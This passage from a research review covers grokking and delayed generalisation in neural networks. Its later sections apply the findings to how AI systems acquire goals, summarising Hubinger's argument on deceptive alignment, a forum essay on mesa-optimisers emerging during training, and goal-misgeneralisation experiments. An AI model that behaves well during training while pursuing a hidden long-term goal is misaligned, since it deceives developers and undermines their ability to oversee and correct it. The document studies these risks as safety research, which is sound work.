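To prevent the collapse, Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly: x + 1 for positive logits and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. With this replacement, which they call StableMax, networks trained on 40% of the addition table grokked without regularisation while their weight norms increased. But even with perfect arithmetic, StableMax would keep the gradient large long after softmax had made it tiny. If the correct logit is 10 and the other 112 are −10, for example, the ordinary loss is about 0.0000002 and the StableMax loss is about 0.65.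 The comparison between 32-bit and 64-bit runs is therefore better evidence that rounding matters.

The logits grow so large because enlarging the weights keeps lowering the cross-entropy after every training answer is right. Prieto and colleagues found that, after the networks had fitted their data, updates to the output layers pointed largely along the existing weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9. They removed this part of the gradient by using

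∇L − [(w·∇L)/(w·w)] w

in place of ∇L. A transformer trained this way on subtraction reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs within 400 steps, without weight decay or an initial memorising phase.

A small step at right angles to the weights hardly changes their norm, so the method of Prieto and colleagues resembles the experiment in which Zhang and colleagues held the norm at 30 and the delay largely disappeared. Zhang and colleagues compared their result with the equilibrium states of a sampler, while Prieto and colleagues explain theirs by the removal of useless growth in the logits. Both explanations fit the disappearance of the delay, so it can't be used to choose between them.

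### Slingshots

Adaptive optimisers such as Adam divide each gradient by a running average of its recent size. After a long period of small gradients, a small disturbance can therefore produce a large step, and a stalled network can start changing again. In 2022, Thilak and colleagues described repeated cycles in the norm of the last layer, which they named slingshots and linked to grokking. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) summarises the pattern as jumps in generalisation that accompany unstable training and rapid weight growth, but cautions that the causal role of the weight norm is unclear.

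Prieto and colleagues suggest that slingshots prevent a complete softmax collapse, which would explain why they sometimes lead to grokking without weight decay. Slingshots can't be a general cause of the delay or of its end, because Kumar and colleagues' network grokked with plain gradient descent.

### A race between two speeds

A delay appears only if a network memorises faster than it generalises, whatever makes generalisation slow. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) measured the two speeds separately. They trained transformers of many sizes on half of the modular division table and recorded how long each took to generalise. They then trained the same networks on random answers containing the same amount of information, to time memorisation alone.

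They estimate that their networks can store about 0.785 bits per weight. If f is the share of this capacity that the training answers take up, the time to memorise fits

epochs ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1f).

For division modulo 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits. By this formula, a network with 110,000 weights needs about 3,100 epochs to memorise them, while one with 550,000 needs about 37. The time to generalise falls less steeply as networks get larger. Small networks therefore generalised without a delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise, while larger ones memorised first.

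The network size at which the two times are equal correlated with the size at which all ten random seeds showed a delay, though with a systematic offset. Song and Ye's formulas also implied that no network of any size would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168. At moduli of 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed a delay in every seed.

Prieto and colleagues instead changed the inputs to make the training pairs harder to memorise, replacing the arbitrary symbol for each number with a random 14-digit binary code. Accuracy on training and unseen pairs then rose together. Changing a network's inputs or size also changes its function prior, so neither experiment excludes a Bayesian contribution. But Song and Ye could estimate where delays begin from two training times, without measuring any volumes. Their account doesn't explain why generalising takes as long as it does, and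 the runs they used to measure that time may have included some memorising.

### Delays without SGD or a neural network

A model can show a delay even if it has only one solution and no features to learn. Take a linear model with two weights whose errors are e₁ and e₂. Suppose that the training data happen to vary very little along the second input, while new data vary equally along both:

training loss = ½(e₁² + 0.001e₂²), test loss = ½(e₁² + e₂²).

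Gradient descent shrinks e₁ as e^(−t) and e₂ as e^(−0.001t). If both errors start at 1, the training loss falls below 1% of its initial value after 2.4 units of time, but the test loss takes about 2,000. The second error barely affects the training loss, so gradient descent corrects it slowly. Levi and colleagues (2024) analysed this kind of delay in linear regression. Lyu and colleagues point out that the transition in linear regression can look sharp if one defines accuracy as the fraction of test points with an error below a small threshold.

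Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, found the same kind of delay in explicitly Bayesian training. Their method, variational inference, adjusts a simple distribution until it approximates the posterior. For linear regression, the distribution is a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, which change as

dμ/dt = b − Aμ and dΣ/dt = 2I − AΣ − ΣA.

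Here I is the identity matrix, b comes from the data, and A combines the curvature of the training loss with the strength of the prior. The mean and covariance stop changing at μ = A⁻¹b and Σ = A⁻¹, which are their values in the exact posterior. In a direction where A has eigenvalue a, the error in the mean shrinks as e^(−at), so the mean converges last in the directions that the data and prior constrain least. Training error again falls before test error. A stronger prior raises every a and speeds up the slow directions, much as weight decay does in grokking.

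This process ends at the exact posterior, so a delay isn't evidence that training will end anywhere else. It isn't evidence of a posterior either, because gradient descent on the two-weight model produces a delay without any Bayesian interpretation. Miller, O'Neill and Bui's finding of delays in Gaussian processes has a similar implication. With fixed settings, Gaussian process regression has an exact formula for its posterior, so there is no training period in which a delay could occur. The delay has to come from a step-by-step search for the settings or from an approximation. Prieto and colleagues cite work by Mallinar and colleagues in which models that weren't neural networks grokked modular arithmetic without gradient-based training, so the delay isn't unique to SGD.

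Qchohi and Rossi also applied variational inference to a transformer that had to infer a modular arithmetic rule from examples in its input. Networks drawn from the approximate posterior disagreed at first, and their disagreement fell sharply at around the time the transformer generalised. The approximation was a single Gaussian over the weights, however, so it could describe uncertainty around one solution but not how posterior probability divides between distant memorising and generalising regions.

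### What would show that the route matters?

Many processes produce a delay, so the finished networks are a better test. Once a sampler reaches equilibrium, its starting point no longer affects the distribution of its samples, whereas a network that depends on its training path could still vary with its initial weights or learning rate schedule.

Differences between random seeds don't settle whether training samples from the posterior, because posterior samples also differ. If the posterior gives one algorithm a probability of 70% and another 30%, a sampler would end with the first in about seven runs out of ten. It is more useful to compare groups of runs that share a posterior but start or proceed differently. If large initial weights led to the first algorithm in 90 runs out of 100 and small ones in 50 out of 100, at most one group could match the posterior.

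The posterior has to stay the same, and changing the architecture, the data or the weight decay can change it. Changing the initial weights can change P_B but not the equilibrium of Langevin dynamics. The overall scale of those weights is a particularly good thing to vary in ReLU networks without bias terms, as in Peleg and Hein's experiments, because there it doesn't affect P_B over classifications either.

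Earlier experiments suggest that the route does leave a mark. The starting weights mattered in Varma and colleagues' experiments, and the waiting time mattered in Chan and colleagues'. But both effects could have appeared because training stopped too soon.

### The same features with different weights

In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) varied only the scale of the initial weights. Large initial weights produced grokking and small ones produced "steady" learning, in which accuracy on new data followed training accuracy more closely. One task was addition modulo 113, with 70% of the pairs in the training set. The other was to classify pictures from the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that point up or down, as ordered or disordered.

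The finished networks used the same features whether they had grokked or learned steadily. In the Ising task, the final neurons responded to the energy of the grid, which depends on how many neighbouring spins disagree. In modular addition, individual neurons specialised in single frequencies. On a measure that equals about 0.5 for a neuron using the sine and cosine of one frequency, grokked networks averaged 0.43 and steadily trained ones 0.53.

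Manning-Coe and colleagues then removed the smallest weights in each layer and measured how quickly accuracy fell. On modular addition, steadily trained networks could lose more weights than grokked ones before accuracy fell, and this advantage grew as the initial weights became smaller. The estimated LLC was unrelated to how compressible a network was in this sense. If all these networks answer every pair correctly, the initial scale affected their weights but not the function they compute, and the Bayesian sampling hypothesis covers only the function.

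The evidence has several limits. The more compressible networks also had a higher training loss, so they hadn't reached the same point in training. The runs lasted 1,000 epochs, and longer training might have removed the difference. The largest figure, a network that lost 95% of its weights for a 5% drop in accuracy, came from a run with ten times as much weight decay, which changes the posterior. The pattern didn't appear in the Ising task, and it disappeared from modular addition when the batch size rose from 64 to 200. Larger batches reduce noise, so a slow sampler should depend on its starting point for longer. The pattern's disappearance therefore suggests that incomplete sampling isn't the whole explanation.

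The two tasks also differed during the delay. In modular addition, the frequencies became clearer while accuracy on new data stayed low. In the Ising task, the features didn't improve before generalisation, and the weights moved almost straight towards zero, as they would under weight decay alone. The Ising runs used a weight decay of 0.1, compared with 0.00003 for addition, so this difference may come from the settings rather than the tasks. Either way, lazy training and weight-decay drift can both contribute to grokking.

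### Two algorithms for the same table

Networks can also fill in the same addition table with different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied transformers that learned addition modulo 59. Some used the circular algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which the paper calls the Clock. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible.

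Others used what they call the Pizza algorithm. It places both numbers on a circle, takes the midpoint between them, and works out the answer from the direction of that midpoint. For each frequency w, the two algorithms score a candidate answer c to a + b as

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c)),

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the Pizza score is small when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of a twelve-hour clock, and the same is true of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Networks make up for this by using several circles with different spacings. In one network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the logits from each circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

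Zhong and colleagues could change which algorithm a network learned by adjusting how much of the attention mechanism it kept. Networks with little attention usually learned the Pizza algorithm, and those with more learned the Clock. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the Clock. But attention and width are parts of the architecture, so changing them also changes the prior and the posterior, and a Bayesian sampler could switch algorithms at the same settings. Zhong and colleagues report that small changes in initialisation can also affect which algorithm is learned, but unless such a change shifts the proportion of runs that learn each algorithm, it is no different from variation between seeds.

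How different the Clock and Pizza algorithms are depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method of identifying a number from several partial clues. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the groups together single out the right one. After a suitable relabelling of the inputs, neurons from Pizza networks look almost identical to simpler ones. A posterior over functions would not distinguish the two algorithms, a posterior over algorithms might, and a posterior over weights would distinguish even two copies of the Clock that use different frequencies.

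### Collapse after grokking

A network that has generalised can stop generalising if training continues. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a network on 1,000 handwritten digits for ten million steps without weight decay, starting from weights eight times their usual size. Accuracy on new digits peaked at around one million steps and then fell to about 50%, while accuracy on the training digits stayed perfect. They also report a collapse in a transformer trained on modular addition. They call the pattern anti-grokking. Unlike Varma and colleagues' ungrokking, it happened without any change to the training set.

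The digit network used 64-bit arithmetic and squared error, so the softmax rounding that Prieto and colleagues studied can't have caused its collapse. Prakash and Martin looked for the cause with WeightWatcher, a diagnostic tool that Martin developed. It shuffles the entries of each weight matrix, which should leave something like random noise, and then searches for eigenvalues too large for noise. It found none in the first two layers up to peak accuracy, but an average of 7.5 in the first layer by the end. Such outliers survive shuffling if the entries themselves are abnormal, for example because their average is far from zero. The first layer also developed patterns resembling particular digits. The outliers and digit patterns accompany the collapse but don't prove what caused it. AdamW may have contributed, because it rescales tiny gradients into substantial steps and can keep moving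 the weights when almost no training loss remains.

Weight decay made a large difference. With a weight decay of 0.01, accuracy on new digits fell slightly from its peak and then levelled off. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the same result. Small weights don't always prevent a decline, since Lyu and colleagues saw misgrokking with weight decay, on a task chosen so that the late solution would fail.

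A collapse is harder for the Bayesian account to explain than a delay, because a sampler should seldom leave a region that holds nearly all of the posterior. Without weight decay, however, the weights may have no equilibrium distribution, in which case we can't infer from the collapse that the network moved to a less probable region. P_B is still well defined, and it stays the same while accuracy on new digits rises and falls. So if P_SGD agreed with P_B at the peak, it would no longer agree by the end of the run.

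## Which objective does a network hold when training stops?

Two networks can have the same training loss and still pursue different goals in a new situation. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) gives the example of an agent that had to collect a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent is still competent outside its training data but pursues something its developers didn't intend.

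Grokking suggests that the objective a network holds could depend on when training stops, because the function a network computes can change long after it has fitted its training data. If objectives can change in the same way, two developers who use the same training recipe for different lengths of time could produce networks with different objectives, and their training curves wouldn't show the difference.

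### How many runs have yet to switch?

Suppose the two states in the two-state model of the delay are two goals that earn the same reward in training. A network leaves the first goal with probability 0.0001 at each step, and a free-energy gap of 10 favours the second. After 10,000 steps, 37% of runs still have the first goal. That share falls to 0.1% after about 69,000 steps.

In practice nobody knows the switching rate. If rates of 0.0001 and 0.000001 per step are equally plausible, the chance that a network still has the first goal after 50,000 steps is the average of 0.7% and 95%, or about 48%. The long-run posterior doesn't improve this estimate, because it gives the second goal more than 99.99% at either rate, and neither does the training loss, because it is the same for both goals.

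It would help to test finished networks in situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour. If 100 independent runs all had the second goal, a developer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such runs still have the first. But developers rarely train a large model 100 times, and they would have to think of the right situations to test.

### Path dependence and early checks

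Hubinger distinguishes two ways in which training might work. If path dependence is high, runs that fit the same data can end in very different networks, depending on what each one learned along the way. If it is low, similar runs end in essentially the same simple solution whatever happened early on. The difference affects what developers can do about goals:

| | Early circuits last | Later transitions erase early circuits |
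|---|---|---|
| Checking for a bad goal halfway through training | Informative about the finished network | May be out of date by the end |
| Correcting a goal early | Likely to have a lasting effect | The effect may disappear |
| Predicting the final goal from a prior over networks | Unreliable without the history of the run | More reliable |
| Repeating another laboratory's training | Small differences can matter | Small differences matter little |

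Grokking is an example of the right-hand column. Someone inspecting Nanda and colleagues' network at epoch 1,400 would have found mostly memorised answers, which would have been a poor guide to the finished network. Knowing that the circular algorithm is simple for this architecture to implement would have been a better guide.

Hubinger allows that a network's early state and the results of similar runs could both predict how it will turn out. Agreement between random seeds also does not prove that the path training takes is unimportant. Nearly every seed might reach the same solution under the usual recipe, while a brief change early in training, such as a different penalty on the weights for the first hundred steps, might lead to a different solution that lasts. For developers who want to steer training, the effect of such a change matters more than agreement between seeds.

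As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger cites copies of the language model BERT that generalised very differently after the same further training. Grokking is part of the evidence for low path dependence, since the network ends at the exact algorithm whatever it did during the long memorising phase. Hubinger also cites Mingard and colleagues' comparison of training with random sampling as evidence for low path dependence. But Mingard and colleagues stopped training at about the moment the network fitted its data, when a grokking network has only memorised. Grokking therefore supports low path dependence only when training continues long enough for the network to reach the exact algorithm.

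Even then, the answer is clearer for the function a network computes than for its mechanism. Zhong and colleagues' Clock and Pizza networks compute the same sums with different algorithms. The difference doesn't matter to anyone who only needs correct sums, but it could matter if the mechanism determines what a system does in situations that training never covered.

### Deceptive alignment with and without path dependence

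Hubinger uses the distinction to ask how likely deceptive alignment is. A deceptively aligned network behaves as its developers want during training because this serves a different goal, which it will pursue once it has the opportunity. Hubinger assumes that training is varied and demanding enough that the network has to understand fully what the developers want. Three kinds of network would then perform equally well:

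- an internally aligned network, which has the intended goal built in;
- a corrigibly aligned network, which aims at whatever its developers want and works out what that is;
- a deceptively aligned network, which has some unrelated long-term goal and plays along.

If path dependence is high, the order of learning matters most. Early in training, a network picks up rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as moving to the right. To become internally aligned, it would have to perfect these substitutes before it learned how its training works. Hubinger considers this unlikely, because improving either the substitutes or the network's understanding of training brings diminishing returns, so gradient descent should improve both at once. Corrigible alignment needs a reliable internal pointer to what the developers want, and every inaccuracy in the pointer reduces performance.

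Deceptive alignment requires a smaller change. Once the network understands its training, turning its crude substitute for the intended goal into a long-term goal gives it a reason to use everything it knows about what the developers want, which immediately improves its training performance. After that, its real goal no longer affects its performance, so gradient descent does not push against that goal.

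If path dependence is low, Hubinger compares the finished networks by simplicity and speed. Simplicity favours deception, because almost any long-term goal can lead to it and some of those goals are very short to specify, whereas the intended goal may be complicated. Speed favours aligned networks, because a deceptive network has to work out the desired behaviour from its own goal every time. Hubinger expects simplicity to matter more, and concludes that training favours deceptive alignment whether path dependence is high or low, though he thinks low is slightly more likely. The size of the effect is unknown. If aligned networks have a disadvantage of 10 bits, the odds against them are about 1,000 to 1, which a modest intervention might overcome, but a disadvantage of 10,000 bits would require a very different way of training.

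Grokking gives a reason to distrust part of this argument. Networks learn modular addition even though wrong tables vastly outnumber the right one, and the number of possible goals is similarly a poor guide to which goal training finds. Which solution training finds depends on how much of weight space each one fills and how easily training can reach it, and nobody has measured either for goals. Hubinger compares the simplest goal of each kind instead of counting goals, but this comparison still assumes that the length of a goal's description determines how often training finds it.

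To imitate the intended goal, a deceptive network must be able to find what its developers want among everything it knows. Storing how to do this could take as much information as storing the pointer in a corrigibly aligned network. Hubinger answers that the deceptive network can work out what its developers want each time it runs, which uses computation instead of weights.

An audience member questioned the use of grokking as evidence, reporting that it disappears without weight decay. Hubinger agreed and suggested that weight decay may be what makes training favour simple solutions, or that without it the gradient may be too small to change anything. Prieto and colleagues later found rounding errors consistent with the second suggestion. But some networks grok without weight decay, so the audience member's claim is too strong.

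Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, rejects the conclusion. Wheaton expects developers to keep pre-training models on text and then training them to follow directions within ethical limits. Deceptive alignment would then require four separate properties, including goal-directed behaviour. This disagreement is mostly about the order in which a model acquires its abilities and goals. Experiments on modular addition can't settle it, because a network that adds numbers has no knowledge of its training and no long-term goals.

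### Could an optimiser appear suddenly?

*Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*, an essay on an online forum, describes a more specific danger. A mesa-optimiser is a part of a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. The essay imagines an agent that has memorised a complicated set of good actions and continues to train with a penalty on complexity. An optimising circuit that chooses the same actions by planning might be much simpler. It could take control in a few kinds of situation at first, provided that

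complexity of the memorised actions there > complexity of the optimiser + complexity of recognising those situations.

A better optimiser would match the memorised actions in more situations and so gain more control. Training selects it only for matching those actions, so it could do almost anything elsewhere. If it were far more capable than the mechanism it replaced, it might also have spare capacity to recognise that training was selecting it.

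The essay anticipates the objection that developers could stop training before grokking. Large models may be grokking many small things all the time, with the separate transitions blending into one smooth loss curve. An optimiser could then appear during ordinary training without a noticeable change in the overall curve.

One reader replied that grokking doesn't supply the mechanism the essay needs, because it arises in set-ups materially different from language-model training. This reader drew the weaker lesson that simple solutions that generalise often exist but need many parts of a network to work together, and that both explicit and implicit regularisation favour them once there is enough data. Another reader asked why test loss should ever rise and fall again if small transitions are happening all the time, and suggested that rules vary widely in how hard they are to find, while memorised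 answers are all about equally hard. A network would then learn the easy rules first, memorise next and find the hard rules last.

The word "suddenly" can also mislead, since the circular algorithm in Nanda and colleagues' main run had been developing long before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. Someone who knew which frequencies to measure could have watched it grow. If an optimiser developed similarly, it might form slowly but change the network's behaviour abruptly. However, Nanda and colleagues identified the frequencies in the finished network and then looked back, whereas a developer would have to recognise an unfamiliar optimiser while it was still forming.

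The inequality in the essay is plausible but may not hold, because planning needs both a model of the environment and a search procedure, and each adds to the optimiser's complexity. Grokking shows that a compact rule can replace memorised answers for a table generated by an exact rule, but not that a general-purpose planner is the simplest replacement for a large collection of learned habits.

### Where goals differ from addition tables

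The held-out pairs in a grokking experiment are drawn at random from the same table as the training pairs. A developer can detect memorisation by keeping some of the data aside in this way. But held-out data of the same kind can't be used to tell apart two goals that always coincide in training, because they coincide on that data too. For example, in a game where the goal could be either to go right or to get the coin, both earn the same score on every new level that has the coin at the right-hand edge.

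A memorising network hasn't learned a rival goal either, because it does little better than guessing on unseen sums, whereas an agent with the wrong goal remains competent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests for a suspected wrong goal by scoring how well agents achieve it, a score that training never uses. On levels where the two goals conflict, the agents did well on the wrong goal while doing badly on the right one. They also did well where the goals agreed, so general incompetence didn't explain their failures. An equivalent test for a memorising network would check whether it follows some other rule on unseen pairs.

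Modular addition also has one obvious generalisation, while real training data often allow several. Suppose the training set for addition modulo 97 contained only pairs whose sum is below 97. Wrapping around at 97 would fit every example, and so would ordinary addition with results capped at 96. A network could move from memorising to either rule, and testing it on held-out pairs with sums below 97 wouldn't show which rule it had learned. Networks trained only on the entries that two multiplication tables share sometimes learn one full table, sometimes the other and often neither.

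*Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* describes similar variation in a classification task whose training data fit both a counting rule and a hierarchical rule. With brackets, a counting rule would accept ")(" because it has one of each kind, while a hierarchical rule would reject it. LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, consistently learned the hierarchical rule, while transformers learned various rules depending on their random seeds and hyperparameters.

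The closest link between grokking and goals is Varma and colleagues' account of competing circuits, which could apply to two goals just as well as to a lookup table and an algorithm. Weight decay would then gradually shift the network toward the goal that needs smaller weights, while training performance stayed the same. In modular addition, the circuit that needs smaller weights is the one people want. With goals, it might be an unintended one, such as moving to the right, and longer training would then entrench it.

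### Strategies that appear and then fade

Some transformers change strategy late in training without losing training accuracy. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to label images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled images followed by a ninth to classify, and three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth. The network could copy the label from those three, which is in-context learning. It could also memorise the labels in its weights, because each character always had the same label.

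Two tests separated the strategies. One assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random in each input, so only copying from the context could beat 50%. The other removed all matching images from the context, so only memorised labels could help. The ability to learn from context appeared, peaked and then faded, while the networks slowly came to rely on memorised labels. Training accuracy was 100% and the training loss continued to fall. Earlier work with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, and had shown no sign that the ability would disappear. Most of the new runs lasted up to 50 million steps.

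This is good evidence that the stopping time can determine which of two equally accurate strategies a network uses. The change goes in the opposite direction to grokking, from a more general strategy to a less general one. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights as weight decay does, seemed to prevent the fading. Making the network deeper didn't prevent it and had no consistent effect on its timing. Each experiment used only two random seeds, though the pattern appeared in many settings.

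A related ability also fades in language models. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) tested whether MultiBERT models could infer the part of speech of a random symbol from context alone. They could early in training, but the ability later declined as they came to rely on stored information about individual words.

Parts of the old strategy sometimes survive in the new one. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that the final strategy was a hybrid that still used the context as well as the weights. It shared parts of its circuitry with in-context learning, and in-context learning could appear quickly only if the final strategy was already developing slowly. If a developer finds some of the final strategy's components halfway through training, they may therefore be parts that both strategies use.

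Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, give a free-energy explanation of a similar change. Each of their inputs was a series of up to 16 examples of the form

y = t·x + noise,

where t is a hidden list of eight numbers. In each training set, t came from a fixed collection of M lists. A network can compare the examples with the M lists it has seen, which is the most accurate method in training. It can also use ridge regression, a standard way of estimating t that works for new lists too. The researchers trained transformers with 2.65 million weights at many values of M and tested them on new lists:

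| Lists in the training set | What the network did |
|---|---|
| Very few | Went directly to the method specialised to the known lists |
| 16 to 128 | Moved towards ridge regression, then changed to the specialised method |
| 182 or 256 | Ended somewhere between the two |
| 362 or more | Went to ridge regression and stayed there |

In the second row, error on new lists fell and later rose. Carroll and colleagues explain this by the same trade-off between loss and LLC as in the pentagon and hexagon network. With a moderate number of lists, the specialised method has a lower loss but a higher LLC, so it has more posterior weight than ridge regression only when there are enough data. Their estimates broadly agreed with this explanation. The specialised method's LLC rose with M and overtook that of ridge regression at about the point where the change of method appeared.

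The theory doesn't explain the last row. If the specialised method has even a slightly lower loss, the posterior should eventually give it more probability than ridge regression, yet these networks kept using ridge regression. The researchers couldn't tell whether the networks lacked capacity, needed more training or differed from a Bayesian sampler in some deeper way. They also note that this trade-off doesn't explain grokking, where complexity falls while the loss stays about the same, unless the smaller terms in the free energy are responsible.

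In all of these experiments, the network changes how it predicts a label, a word or a number, but nothing indicates that it has acquired a different goal. The experiments still remove one objection to the inference from grokking, because they show networks switching late in training between two competent ways of doing the same task.

### Delayed generalisation in language-model pretraining

If language models grokked during pretraining, when training stopped would matter directly for them. Whether they do grok is hard to test because they see most of their pretraining text at most a few times, and there is no natural division between training and test cases for a particular skill.

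Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, made such a division for grammar. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail and checked which sentence a model assigned the higher probability. For each pair, they found the short phrase containing the difference, such as "the cats sleep" versus "the cats sleeps". A pair counted as exposed if either version of the phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise. The models had 35, 60 or 130 million weights and trained for 2,000 steps on about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

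On five grammatical patterns, the 60-million-weight models reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs before they did on unexposed pairs. To check that this lag wasn't due to how the pairs happened to be split, Muckatira and colleagues compared it with the lags from 1,000 random splits of the same sizes. The lag was significant in at least two of three training runs for each pattern. The researchers excluded a sixth pattern because it showed no lag, so the five aren't a representative sample of grammar.

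The random splits rule out an effect of group size, but common words could still explain the lag. Phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words than phrases that don't, and a model may learn the grammar of common words first even if it never memorises a phrase. The lag also differs from grokking in the usual sense, because both accuracies rise during the same short period of early training, and the models don't fit the exposed pairs perfectly before they improve on the others.

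*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) finds no delay between memorisation and improved test performance across a whole model. Different training data reach low loss at different times, and there is no single moment when most of the data are memorised or when most test scores jump. The paper does find the delay within four matched sets of mathematical training and test data, where test performance jumped after the training loss had levelled off. Muckatira and colleagues object that the tests followed additional fine-tuning, so pretraining alone may not have produced the jumps.

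These results give some support to the idea that a smooth training curve hides many small transitions. They concern grammar and mathematics, where success means giving a correct answer. Neither work tests which objective a model would pursue if it had a choice.

### How goals change during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions, provides more direct evidence about goals. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In their main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of training levels and in a random place in the rest. The network went through three stages:

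1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the top-left corner, picking up the cheese if it lay on the way.
3. It went directly to the cheese.

Each stage lasted a long time and ended quickly. In the run that Elliott and colleagues illustrate, stopping at checkpoint 2,000 would have left an agent that headed for the corner, though the designer might have wanted one that seeks cheese. The average LLC over 25 networks rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Elliott and colleagues proved that a generalised posterior over agents obeys the same kind of free-energy formula as in ordinary learning, with lost reward in place of the loss. With little data, a simple agent with the wrong goal can therefore have more posterior mass than a complex one with the right goal.

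Unlike grokking, these changes are visible in the reward. An agent that only moves up and left can reach randomly placed cheese only if the cheese isn't below it or to its right. Counting grid positions gives a 29% chance that the agent can reach it. The corner-seeking agent therefore misses the cheese in 71% of the random levels, or about 42% of all training levels, which a developer would almost certainly notice.

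The problem becomes harder to see when training levels that separate the goals are rare. With cheese in a random place in 1% of levels, the corner-seeking agent would fail in only 0.7% of them. The free-energy formula implies that the posterior changes its preference at the number of episodes n for which

n / ln n = difference in LLC / difference in average reward.

With the measured LLCs and no discount for slower routes, this gives about 4,000 episodes in the main setting and about 370,000 when only 1% of levels are random. These figures leave out the constants in the free energy. Elliott and colleagues say the relation between this posterior and the results of actual training is still unknown, so the figures aren't forecasts of when a real agent would change.

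Networks skipped the corner-seeking stage and went straight from the first stage to the third when the reward fell more slowly with route length and at least 60% of levels were random. When the cheese was always in the corner in training, the agent learned to seek the corner and kept doing so when the cheese was elsewhere.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, varied the order of training. Their agents moved through mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. Twelve agents trained on one object for 3 million steps, and 96 copies of them then trained on a second object for another 3 million. The researchers gave each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs and 100 trials per pair.

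The agents' choices were fairly consistent, in that a single score for each object correctly predicted, for about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, which object an agent would choose more often. Agents continued to value features of their first object after training on the second, even when the second object lacked those features. If the two objects shared a feature, agents valued it more strongly and learned to value the second object's other feature much less. Reversing the training order could significantly change an agent's final preferences.

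This is evidence of path dependence in goals. After 3 million steps of the second stage, the agents hadn't reached the equilibrium a sampler would reach, though longer training might have weakened the effect of the first object. The result fits the left-hand column of the table on path dependence and suggests that it could be worth checking for unwanted goals before a second stage of training.

No study has measured a network's objective before and after a grokking transition with training reward at its maximum both times. Elliott and colleagues observed goals change as the reward improved, and Brown and Young changed the task between stages. The cheese environment could be used for this test, because seeking the corner and seeking the cheese earn the same reward if the cheese is always in the corner during training. Researchers could continue training with weight decay long after the reward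 levels off and regularly test the agent with the cheese elsewhere. They could also start with an agent that already seeks cheese and see whether it gradually comes to seek the corner. The measured LLCs suggest that the corner is the simpler goal, but they come from training that included cheese in other places, so predicting the result would require new measurements.
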